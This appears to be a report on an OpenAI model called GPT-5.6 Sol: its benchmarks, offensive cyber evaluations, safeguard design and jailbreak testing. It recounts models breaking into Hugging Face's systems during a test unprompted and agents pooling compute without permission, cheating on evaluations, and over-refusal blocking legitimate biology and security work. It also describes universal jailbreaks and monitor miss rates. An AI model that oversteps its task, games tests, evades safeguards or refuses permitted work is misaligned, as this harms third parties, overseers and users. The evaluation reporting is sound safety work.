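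A model that generates tokens more slowly can still finish first if it needs fewer of them, so these figures don't disprove OpenAI's claim. But the evidence that Sol costs less is much stronger than the evidence that it is faster.

### What did users think?

Willison, who had early access to Sol, called it "very competent" but had not found it better than Fable at the complex programming he was doing. Sankrityayan (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Claude Fable 5*, gave Fable a slight edge in general intelligence but preferred Sol for programming, speed and price. The two disagree about programming, much as the benchmarks do.

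Even in OpenAI's launch post, Oskar Schulz, the president of Cursor, called GPT-5.6 only "one of the strongest models" his company had tested.

The data company Toloka was more critical. It found that GPT-5.6 typically kept acting after it had done the intelligent part of a task. In all eleven other cases where Toloka compared a model with its predecessor, the newer model did better. Toloka advised companies to test both versions on their own work before upgrading their agents, rather than upgrade because of leaderboard scores. It also found that "xhigh" effort helped Terra but not Sol.

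This was sensible advice for a company that already used Fable. Sol's price made it worth trying, but if an employee had to correct the result, their time could cost more than the dollar or two saved per task.

### The race since July

Sol and Fable 5 competed at the top only briefly. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 at the start of September, just before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. On a later version of the Intelligence Index, Fable 5.1 scored 66 and Sol 61, turning the earlier near tie into a five-point lead for Anthropic. Fable 5.1 also succeeded in 92% of attempts in the Ruby on Rails test, at about half of Fable 5's cost.

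GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 again had different strengths. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page, which also lists results from other benchmarks, shows Astra ahead by 68.1% to 40.0% on a test of scientific work at the command line. Fable 5.1 is ahead by 47.5% to 45.1% on a test of designing software libraries for other agents to use, though Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 beats both.

In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The table compares them with earlier and rival models on version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, which has 122 public tasks.

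| Model | Company | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 46.9% |
| Qwen 4 | Alibaba | 46.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 43.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 30.3% |

OpenAI leads Anthropic by 0.6 percentage points in this table, which is less than one task. Alibaba and Google are also within two points of first place. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest score on the original version in July, now scores about 17 percentage points below the leader.

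## How good is GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting software flaws?

GPT-5.6 Sol is very good at finding software flaws and can turn many known ones into working exploits, but in OpenAI's tests it never built a complete exploit for well-protected software such as a modern browser. Where the results allow a comparison, Sol was about level with Claude Mythos Preview and slightly behind Mythos 5. OpenAI and the outside testers tested Sol with safeguards reduced or switched off, so an ordinary user would get less help than the scores suggest.

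### What High and Critical mean

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability in cybersecurity if it removes obstacles to large-scale cyber operations. OpenAI says a model could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A hardened target is a system whose owners have added protections and removed easy ways to break in.

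A model reaches Critical if it can do either of the following:

- find zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) and build working exploits of every severity, in many hardened critical systems, without human help
- devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal

For example, a model that let a criminal gang attack a hundred moderately protected companies instead of five would probably count as High. One that could break into any up-to-date browser or operating system on request would count as Critical.

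OpenAI rated Sol, Terra and Luna High, a rating it had already given to GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates GPT-5.3-Codex's release to February. Terra and Luna are the first smaller, faster members of a model family that OpenAI has rated High in any category. This matters because an attacker who wants to try thousands of targets cares about price, and Luna is the cheapest of the three.

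### The tests for High capability

OpenAI used two tests to decide whether the models qualified as High. One was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles from security competitions in which the player recovers a hidden piece of text, the "flag", by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program, taking a program apart or defeating encryption. OpenAI chose 63 public challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved, even with a lot of computing power, and gave each model a Linux computer with common security tools.

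Sol scored 96.7% on a set of challenges that OpenAI had picked for their difficulty a few months earlier, and all three models passed OpenAI's threshold for High. Sol's score was so close to the maximum that the set was almost useless for measuring OpenAI's best model. The challenges are also public, so the models may have seen some of the solutions in training.

The other test, CVE-Bench, uses real flaws in web applications such as online shops and content management systems. The model has to examine each application from outside, without its source code or a description of the flaw. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges because it had technical trouble with the rest. Its security experts consider these flaws fairly simple, and the test measures how consistently a model can exploit them. Consistency matters because an attacker who succeeds on the first try is harder to detect than one who needs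 fifty. The GPT-5.6 models did slightly better than earlier ones.

### From finding a flaw to exploiting it

Three more tests cover different stages of finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI did not use them to set the ratings, but they show more clearly what Sol can do. The table shows the scores from OpenAI's launch post.

| Test | What the model has to do | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
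| Capture-the-flag | Solve security puzzles | 96.7% | 91.8% | 85.2% | 88.1% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find a flaw and prove that it exists | 71.2% | 57.7% | 48.9% | 45.8% |
| ExploitBench | Make progress toward exploiting a known flaw | 73.5% | 52.9% | 33.2% | 47.9% |
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into a complete exploit | 33.7% | 23.2% | 12.4% | 15.1% |

#### SEC-Bench Pro

This test contains 183 past flaws in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. A JavaScript engine runs the code in web pages, so it constantly handles code from strangers. The model gets an old version of the engine, the location of the relevant code and the general type of flaw, but not the original report or the fix. It must write a program that triggers the flaw. The graders run that program on the old version and on repaired ones to rule out an unrelated crash.

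A success means that the model found and demonstrated the flaw, not that it could have used the flaw to take over a computer.

#### ExploitBench

ExploitBench tests the model on 41 known flaws in V8 and gives it much more information, including a short description of each flaw and the code that fixed it. It measures 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to making the engine run any code the attacker wants. The model gets five attempts at each flaw and earns credit for every capability it shows in at least one attempt.

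Sol's 73.5% therefore means that it demonstrated about 12 of the 16 capabilities per flaw on average, compared with about 8 for GPT-5.5. It does not mean that Sol fully exploited 73.5% of the flaws. The models also attacked the engine alone, which lacks the other protections of a complete browser.

Sol may have seen some of the flaws in training. OpenAI later made a version of the test with 20 newer serious V8 flaws, made public between June and August. Sol scored 11.5% on it, according to the OpenAI figures in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The steep drop doesn't prove that Sol had memorized the older flaws, because the newer figure appears to count only complete success.

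#### ExploitGym

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, created ExploitGym with OpenAI and other AI companies. OpenAI's version in July had 869 challenges, of which 502 involved flaws in ordinary programs written in C or C++, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model gets the code, a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it, and must build an exploit that retrieves a secret from a separate machine. An AI judge checks that the exploit uses the intended flaw, and partial progress earns no credit.

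Sol solved 24.9% of the challenges (about 216 flaws) with a two-hour limit and 33.7% (about 293) with a six-hour limit. An attacker who gives the model more time could therefore get more out of it than a short test would suggest.

The results table's comparison with GPT-5.5 is misleading because the two scores have different time limits. Sol's score is for six hours, while OpenAI says in the text that 15.1% was GPT-5.5's best result with two hours. With two hours, Sol scored 24.9%, which is about two-thirds higher than GPT-5.5's score, not more than double as the table suggests.

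Scores also depend heavily on the test setup, so it is safer to compare models within one set of results than across several. In June, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 25.95% on ExploitGym and 63.1% on SEC-Bench Pro, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Both scores are far higher than GPT-5.5's July scores, and the ExploitGym score is slightly above Sol's two-hour result.

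### Why OpenAI did not rate Sol Critical

OpenAI's decision rests mainly on VulnLMP, the only cybersecurity test that it lists for the Critical threshold. In this internal test, the model looks for new flaws in real, widely used and well-protected software. The model has the source code and can follow many leads at once for days. In June, OpenAI named Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, as two of the targets.

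Programs crash for many reasons, most of which are no use to an attacker, so OpenAI treated a crash only as a lead. To count as stronger evidence, the model's result had to be reproducible by others, and a checking system outside the model's control had to confirm its effect.

Sol kept investigations going for several days, reproduced crashes and wrote explanations of their causes. In its best runs, it gained some control over what the target program did. OpenAI calls this an exploitation primitive, a building block of an exploit. In one case, Sol developed a primitive from a flaw that GPT-5.5 had only been able to use to crash the program.

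However, Sol never combined the parts into a complete exploit. OpenAI attributed this to poor judgment rather than a lack of ideas, saying Sol had trouble deciding which leads to pursue further, turning crashes into something useful, and recognizing when a flaw could only crash a program.

#### How strong is this evidence?

Sol's failed search in VulnLMP doesn't prove that success was impossible, even though the test is realistic and Sol had plenty of time and computing power. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests give a lower bound on the model's abilities, and that better prompts, more time or different software around the model could reveal more. It also didn't publish the number of targets, the number of attempts or the computing power used, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the search was.

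OpenAI also did not make clear how much help Sol had. It wrote that the investigations were "supervised and redirected over time" but did not say whether people or software did this. If people steered the work and Sol still failed, the case against a Critical rating is stronger.

OpenAI reported no VulnLMP results for Terra or Luna. It reasoned that since both did worse than Sol on easier tests, they would also fail where Sol had. This is sensible, although a cheaper model can make many more attempts for the same money.

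The main weakness is that VulnLMP tests for only one of the two abilities that can make a model Critical. It tests whether a model can build exploits for hardened software, but not whether it can plan and carry out a whole attack against a hardened target. The best evidence on the second ability comes from outside testers.

### What did outside testers find?

#### Irregular

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI to run Sol on three sets of challenges. The newest set, FrontierCyber, uses current software and devices with their normal defenses. Nobody has planted a flaw in them, and the model gets a goal but no hint about where to look.

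Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205, or about 5%. Irregular groups the challenges by how hard it expects them to be:

| Expected difficulty | Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 of 44 | 3 of 44 |
| Medium | 10 of 77 | 5 of 80 |
| Hard | 4 of 67 | 3 of 69 |
| Elite | 0 of 9 | 0 of 12 |

Irregular concluded that Sol was only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. With so few successes, some of the gap could be chance.

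The success rate was only 10%, but every success was a break-in to a product that people use. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a zero-day in a popular open-source database that could let someone with a read-only account take over the whole database. Irregular estimated that an experienced specialist would typically need several days to find and exploit it. Another zero-day affected several current phones from a major manufacturer, including fully updated ones, and could let a malicious app read, change or delete other apps' files. Irregular reported all the flaws to the companies or developers responsible.

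GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of these flaws, so the ability to find dangerous zero-days in widely used products predates Sol. The public had been able to use GPT-5.5, with its safeguards on, since April.

Sol was less reliable at longer operations. On CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage attacks, it solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once but succeeded in only 28% of its attempts. It solved all 22 of Irregular's shorter challenges at least once, though its average success rate was 56% on those that involved avoiding detection. Irregular also found that Sol struggled with hardened targets, coordinating an operation and making quick decisions.

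#### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had access to Sol before its release. Its main tests use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that experts build for practice attacks. In one range, called The Last Ones, an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the institute estimated that this would take human experts several working days.

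Sol completed all 32 steps in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. This is a much larger improvement than the one Irregular found, although ten attempts is a small sample. On the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, Sol scored 95% and GPT-5.5 85%, each with a margin of error of about ten points.

Sol did not complete another range, Doing Life, in any of ten attempts. It reached step 21 of 23 in three of them, while GPT-5.5 got that far once. Doing Life has more protections, such as antivirus software on every machine, but the institute considers the two ranges about equally difficult overall.

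These attacks begin after the intruder has gained access to the network. The AI Security Institute says its ranges also had no people defending the network, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, once it was inside and someone had told it to. The institute cautioned that real company networks are larger and more complicated.

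High scores on such tests also call for some caution because the AI Security Institute reported on 21 July that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

### Was Sol "on par" with Mythos?

CNN's unnamed source described GPT-5.6 as "on par" with Mythos. Test results support this fairly well for Mythos Preview, the April model, and slightly less well for Mythos 5.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
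|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 73.5% | 74.2% | 78% |
| The Last Ones, completed attempts | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 at first, 6 of 10 with a newer version | Not reported |

On ExploitBench, the gap between Sol and Mythos Preview is negligible, at about 0.1 capabilities per flaw, out of 16. Mythos 5 was further ahead, by about 0.7. OpenAI wrote in June that Sol matched Mythos Preview with about a third as many output tokens.

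Results on The Last Ones also suggest that Sol and Mythos Preview are roughly equal. The Decoder reported that the original Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version, which completed 6 of 10. Sol had one more success than that, which is far too small a difference to show that it is better. The newer Mythos Preview also completed another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's system card includes no result for Sol on that range, so Mythos may have had an advantage there.

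Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that UK AISI had found that both Mythos 5 and Sol could consistently take over its simulated corporate network. Both models were also far above the earlier trend on Epoch's own index of hacking ability. Officials who were already worried about Mythos therefore had good technical reasons to worry about Sol. The evidence does not support a precise ranking of the two, because OpenAI's table of cybersecurity results compares them on only one test.

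### Is Sol better at defense than attack?

OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at "reliably carrying out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". It argued that defenders could therefore repair their systems before attackers exploited the flaws.

The results support the narrow claim that Sol is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Sol found and demonstrated 71.2% of the flaws in SEC-Bench Pro but built complete exploits for only a third of those in ExploitGym, even though ExploitGym provided each flaw's location. The two tests use different software, so their scores are not directly comparable, but VulnLMP showed the same pattern, with Sol finding promising flaws in hardened software but failing to finish the exploits.

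Sol may not help defenders more than attackers. Finding a flaw is also the first step in an attack, and a skilled criminal could finish Sol's partial exploit by hand. OpenAI's comparison also covers only hardened targets and attacks without human help. Sol took over a weakly defended simulated network in most of its attempts, and many real organizations have weak defenses.

There is less evidence about how well Sol fixes flaws. Every cybersecurity test in OpenAI's system card measures how well the model finds flaws, exploits them or carries out attacks, and none requires it to repair a flaw. Sol's good results on general programming tests suggest that it can write fixes, but a security fix has to remove the flaw completely without breaking anything else.

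Semgrep (2026) compared the three models with GPT-5.5 on code security and estimated that the improvement helped attackers and defenders equally. Semgrep sells tools for finding flaws in code, so it knows the subject but also has products to promote.

Timing can also favor attackers, who need only one system that is still vulnerable. Defenders have to find a flaw, repair it, distribute the repair and wait for users to install it. In one of Irregular's challenges, Sol found a security fix that developers had added to their public code 55 minutes before the test began. Five hours after the fix appeared, Sol had a working exploit for the version people were still using. The developers released the fix four days later.

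Epoch AI nevertheless expected that the most capable models had mostly helped security up to July, citing a large rise in the number of serious flaws that people were reporting and fixing. It thought defenders were ahead probably because OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their models' hacking abilities, which gave defenders better access than attackers. If so, that could change once other companies released equally capable models without the same restrictions. OpenAI itself warned that the defenders' opportunity might narrow.

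### Did the July attack undermine the rating?

On 21 July, twelve days after the public launch, OpenAI disclosed that its models, including Sol, had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an ExploitGym test. The models had used previously unknown flaws, and no one had told them to attack a real company. OpenAI had written in its system card that Sol and Terra could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets in its tests.

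OpenAI (2026) accepted that the attack affected how people should interpret test results. It wrote that UK AISI had shown Sol improving at long, complex operations, and that the incident "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings".

#### The case for a higher rating

A model can reach Critical by devising and carrying out a new attack strategy when given a general goal. The Hugging Face attack looks a lot like that, because the agents were assigned test problems to solve and found their own way through two companies' systems.

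The attack also exposed a limit of OpenAI's capability tests, most of which measure one agent or a group it has set up to cooperate. In July, agents working on separate tasks shared discoveries and computing power without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that this let them achieve far more than any one of them might have alone.

#### The case for keeping it

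An unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 (IM1), carried out most of the attack, and Sol had a smaller part. The attack is therefore better evidence of IM1's abilities than of Sol's.

It could also fit the definition of High, which includes automated operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. For Critical, the targets must be "hardened" and the strategy must be new. Whether Hugging Face was hardened or only reasonably hardened is a matter of judgment, and OpenAI has an interest in the answer because it sets its own ratings and was already selling Sol.

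Epoch AI argued that the attack should not have surprised anyone who had followed the tests. Several independent benchmarks had already shown that leading models could find flaws in real software and use them to break into realistic systems. By this argument, the test results were sound, but people had underestimated what a High rating meant.

#### Did OpenAI reassess Sol?

OpenAI said on 28 July that it would review the matter with its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework after it finished investigating. On 6 August, OpenAI again gave the new versions of Sol and Luna a High rating. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeated that Sol was rated High, not Critical.

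Neither the findings OpenAI published on 26 August nor its September post about Astra announces a result of the promised review or a change to Sol's rating. However, OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol has access to tools during training or testing.

The High rating was reasonable for Sol's ability to build exploits, since OpenAI had looked hard for a complete exploit and found none. OpenAI had weaker grounds for ruling out the other route to a Critical rating, which is carrying out a whole attack against a hardened target. It listed no test of its own for this, and the outside tests mostly covered simulated networks. The July attack made this gap in testing more serious, though it did not show that Sol could have done the same alone.

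### How does Sol compare with GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI considered GPT-6 Astra's abilities enough for a Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra built a complete exploit for a hardened browser, so that opening a file let it run commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control. Sol had done neither in OpenAI's tests.

UK AISI published the clearest comparison on 1 December. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Experts spent five months building it with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*). Unlike other ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route for the attacker to discover, so a model has to find a real weakness that the designers missed (AI Security Institute, 2026, *Cyber Testing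 of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*).

Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

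The table compares Sol with GPT-6 Astra on this and other tests. The figures for FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used a different selection of FrontierCyber challenges from July's.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
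| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August | 11.5% | 39.0% |

Astra is far ahead on every test, with the biggest lead on Zero Energy, where the attacker must complete the whole operation. But Astra solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges, and Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, so a model can cross that threshold and still fail against some of the best-defended systems.

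## How do the safeguards against misuse work, and how did they do in tests?

OpenAI uses several safeguards meant to stop people from using GPT-5.6 for attacks. They caught most of the dangerous material in OpenAI's own tests, and an independent test after the launch found no easy way around them. But experts at UK AISI defeated the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing before the launch, often within hours.

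### One request, several checks

Suppose a stranger asks Sol to hunt for flaws in a program that thousands of companies run, then combine them into a working attack.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to refuse requests for advanced malware or attacks on other people's live systems, but to help with debugging, security education and human-directed searches for flaws. In August, OpenAI reported that Sol scored 0.981 out of 1 for safe answers to cybersecurity requests drawn from real use, up from 0.928 for GPT-5.5. On the most severe biology requests, Sol scored 0.943, slightly worse than GPT-5.5's 0.958.

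If Sol starts to answer anyway, activation classifiers may catch it. Activations are numbers a neural network computes as it processes text, and certain patterns in them can indicate that the model is about to produce something harmful, before the words reach the user. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains separate classifiers for each. Sol and Terra have them, but Luna does not.

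When one of these classifiers finds a worrying pattern, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check finds the content harmless, the answer continues and the user notices only a delay. Otherwise, the system withholds the content.

All three models also have a two-stage monitor. Fast classifiers scan each conversation for sensitive biology or cybersecurity topics. If one flags a conversation, a slower AI model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, reads it, compares the answer with a written list of threats, and blocks the answer if it falls into a high-risk category. The stranger's request would fall into one of these categories, because OpenAI lets only approved users search for flaws on a large scale or develop chained exploits.

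An attacker might split a harmful project into questions that look innocent separately, so OpenAI also reviews accounts that trigger repeated warnings, usually with software and sometimes with human reviewers. It can watch an account more closely, block more of its requests, remove its access to advanced capabilities or ban it. Companies that build apps on the API can give each user an identifier, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole app.

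The layers are most useful if they fail on different requests. In biology, OpenAI trained the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to make them less likely to miss the same requests.

### Why OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer out of a model is of limited use for a serious cyberattack. OpenAI estimates that an AI agent would need dozens to hundreds of exchanges for one, because it has to run commands, read the results and correct its mistakes. Finding a new trick for every exchange would be a lot of extra work for the attacker. A universal jailbreak avoids this work because the same trick works on many different requests.

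Suppose a trick gets past the safeguards nine times in ten, and an attack takes 50 steps. The chance of completing all 50 without a block is about 0.5% (0.9 to the power of 50), compared with 100% for a trick that always works.

OpenAI argues that the effort an attack takes rises exponentially with the number of separate jailbreaks it needs. This is true if one block ends the attack. But if the attacker can retry each failed step, the 50 steps take about 56 attempts on average, so the blocks are barely an obstacle. The argument therefore depends heavily on account review, because attackers who fail repeatedly risk losing their accounts.

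OpenAI designed its cybersecurity safeguards to prevent three disasters: a break-in to industrial control systems, a self-spreading exploit in widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking. It also wants to stop small groups with moderate skills from attacking large numbers of poorly protected targets. Such attacks may be the more immediate danger, since Sol could take over a weakly defended simulated network but struggled with hardened targets.

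OpenAI reasons similarly about biology. It expects that someone trying to make a weapon would need repeated help with problems, so it worries more about sustained assistance than about one answer getting past the safeguards.

### How much did the monitor catch?

OpenAI measured the monitor's recall, the share of dangerous examples it flags. The table shows recall for users' prompts, the model's answers and the two together.

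| Area | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures are higher, presumably because the monitor can catch a dangerous exchange at either point. The monitor still missed about one in 19 of the biology examples and one in five of the cybersecurity examples.

OpenAI built the test set to be hard, with borderline cases from real use, conversations its investigators had picked out, and artificial examples of dangers it had not seen in practice, so a real attacker's chance of success may not be one in five. A blunt request for malware should be easier to catch, and the model would probably refuse some of the requests the monitor missed. But a skilled attacker would try to make requests look borderline, so failures on hard cases matter most.

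Recall is also hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that blocked every conversation would score 100%. OpenAI did not give that rate or the number of test examples alongside these figures.

OpenAI has started preparing for models that could help create new biological threats, a danger beyond the High level it assigned to GPT-5.6. Outside experts helped it design six tasks that stand in for creating such threats. In an early test, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that testers used.

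### Attempts to break the safeguards

#### OpenAI's automated search

OpenAI used AI to search for universal jailbreaks. The search used as much computing as a single Nvidia A100 GPU could do in more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years.

OpenAI then tested Sol on CyberGym, a set of tasks that involve reproducing known software flaws, using the best jailbreak it had found. With the blocking systems off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak was especially dangerous because it barely reduced the model's ability.

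With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the rate fell to 0%.

This shows that OpenAI fixed a serious weakness, but the zero applies only to an attack that OpenAI had used to guide the repairs. The safeguards might do worse against an unfamiliar attack. The improvement also seems to come mostly from the systems around the model. When OpenAI tested Sol without those systems, the model resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 did.

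#### Outside testers

Four private firms, which OpenAI did not name, tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. As they tried each attack, OpenAI let them see the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the classifiers' outputs, whereas an ordinary attacker sees only refusals and delays. OpenAI wrote that it had addressed all the firms' findings before the launch.

UK AISI had similar access and could also read the exact wording of OpenAI's safety policies. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and did not appear to make it less capable. OpenAI did not say whether the institute also looked for jailbreaks in biology.

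OpenAI wrote that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the attacks that UK AISI reported. This is a weaker statement than the one about the private firms, and OpenAI published no retest results for the final version. The institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

In tests of GPT-5.5, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test, according to The Decoder. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

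UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 also seem more serious than the one that preceded the suspension of Claude Fable 5. But Fable was already on sale, while OpenAI had time to make fixes before GPT-5.6's public release.

#### A test after the launch

The best independent evidence about the public version comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. FAR.AI tested four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

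FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Sol or Fable 5 below an estimated cost of $14,000, but it jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cost of jailbreaking differed by more than a hundredfold between the most and least secure models.

This result is compatible with UK AISI's because FAR.AI tested Sol after OpenAI had made its repairs, and UK AISI had inside information that could speed up the search for a weakness. The $14,000 figure is a lower limit on the cost of the attacks FAR.AI tried. That amount would put off most amateurs, but a criminal gang or an intelligence service could easily afford it.

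By the end of July, Sol's safeguards were among the strongest of any public model and made casual misuse difficult, but a determined team of experts might still get past them. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

### What did the safeguards cost honest users?

OpenAI wrote that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of earlier models. Some of this activity may be legitimate, because a security worker testing her employer's server may send almost the same requests as a criminal attacking it. OpenAI did not say how much of the additional blocked activity was malicious.

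At least some of the increase probably comes from stricter rules. OpenAI found that the safety reasoner performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5, so better judgment is unlikely to explain a tenfold rise. The company called its approach conservative and promised to reduce the effect on legitimate users. Users could easily retry blocked ChatGPT or Codex requests with a less capable model.

#### Security workers

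By August, many cyber defenders were facing high refusal rates from leading AI models, including other companies' models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

The same month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its screening could block legitimate defensive work. In response, it expanded access for approved users but did not announce looser rules for everyone else.

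#### Biologists

In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user called csernab complained that ChatGPT and Codex had become much less useful for biology, especially since GPT-5.6. The user said that even debugging code or summarizing papers often produced a message that the content could not be shown. This is one person's account, but OpenAI acknowledges on the help page for its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers".

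The complaint seems to contradict one of OpenAI's test results. Sol scored 0.989 for avoiding unnecessary refusals on harmless requests about advanced biology, up from 0.917 for GPT-5.5. The most likely explanation is that the test covered only the model's own behavior. A classifier or the safety reasoner can block an answer that the model would otherwise produce, and the wording of csernab's message fits that kind of block.

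### Trusted access

OpenAI's main solution for honest users is to give some of them a less restricted version through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. The program already existed for GPT-5.5, when OpenAI described it as a framework based on identity and trust. For GPT-5.6, individuals could verify their identity and organizations could apply on behalf of their teams. Approved users got more help with analyzing malware, confirming flaws and checking that repairs worked.

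On 10 August, OpenAI divided the program into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on Sol, while Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained for security research. OpenAI compared how often the two tiers completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login system.

| Access | Who can apply | Intended work | Advanced requests completed |
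|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Sol | No application needed | Reviewing and repairing code | 1.5% |
| Sol with Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organizations and governments | Analyzing malware, confirming flaws, responding to attacks | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organizations | Developing exploits and testing security with permission | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on these requests. It removes the screening around Sol but leaves Sol's trained refusals in place, and the test suggests that those refusals do most of the blocking when someone openly asks for advanced help. A security tester who needed a working exploit would have gained very little from access to Blue.

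GPT-5.6-Cyber differs from Sol more in how readily it helps than in how capable it is. It did better than Sol on ExploitGym but worse on a test of finding flaws and writing reports about them. On ExploitBench, Sol with Blue access did better under the standard step limit.

That willingness can help defenders. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could combine to escape one of its protections. OpenAI reported the flaws to Google, which issued a fix. Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said in OpenAI's announcement that the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not managed after weeks of occasional attempts.

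#### What remains off limits?

According to OpenAI's help page on Daybreak, approval depends on the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant can help improve security more widely. Companies cannot buy approval. Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue.

Even approved users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test. They have to switch on the reduced safeguards, and they may not pass their access on to customers. OpenAI's separate partner program lets companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build the models into their own security products and services. Monitoring continues in both tiers, and some requests remain blocked even with Red.

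The program creates a risk, because a criminal who stole an approved account would gain its privileges. From 1 September, OpenAI required individual members to use hardware security keys, physical devices that make accounts harder to take over. It also encouraged customers to turn on auto-review for their agents. OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, both from misuse and from the models' own behavior.

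OpenAI has since been stricter with its newest models. Blue still loosens the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red.

#### The biology program

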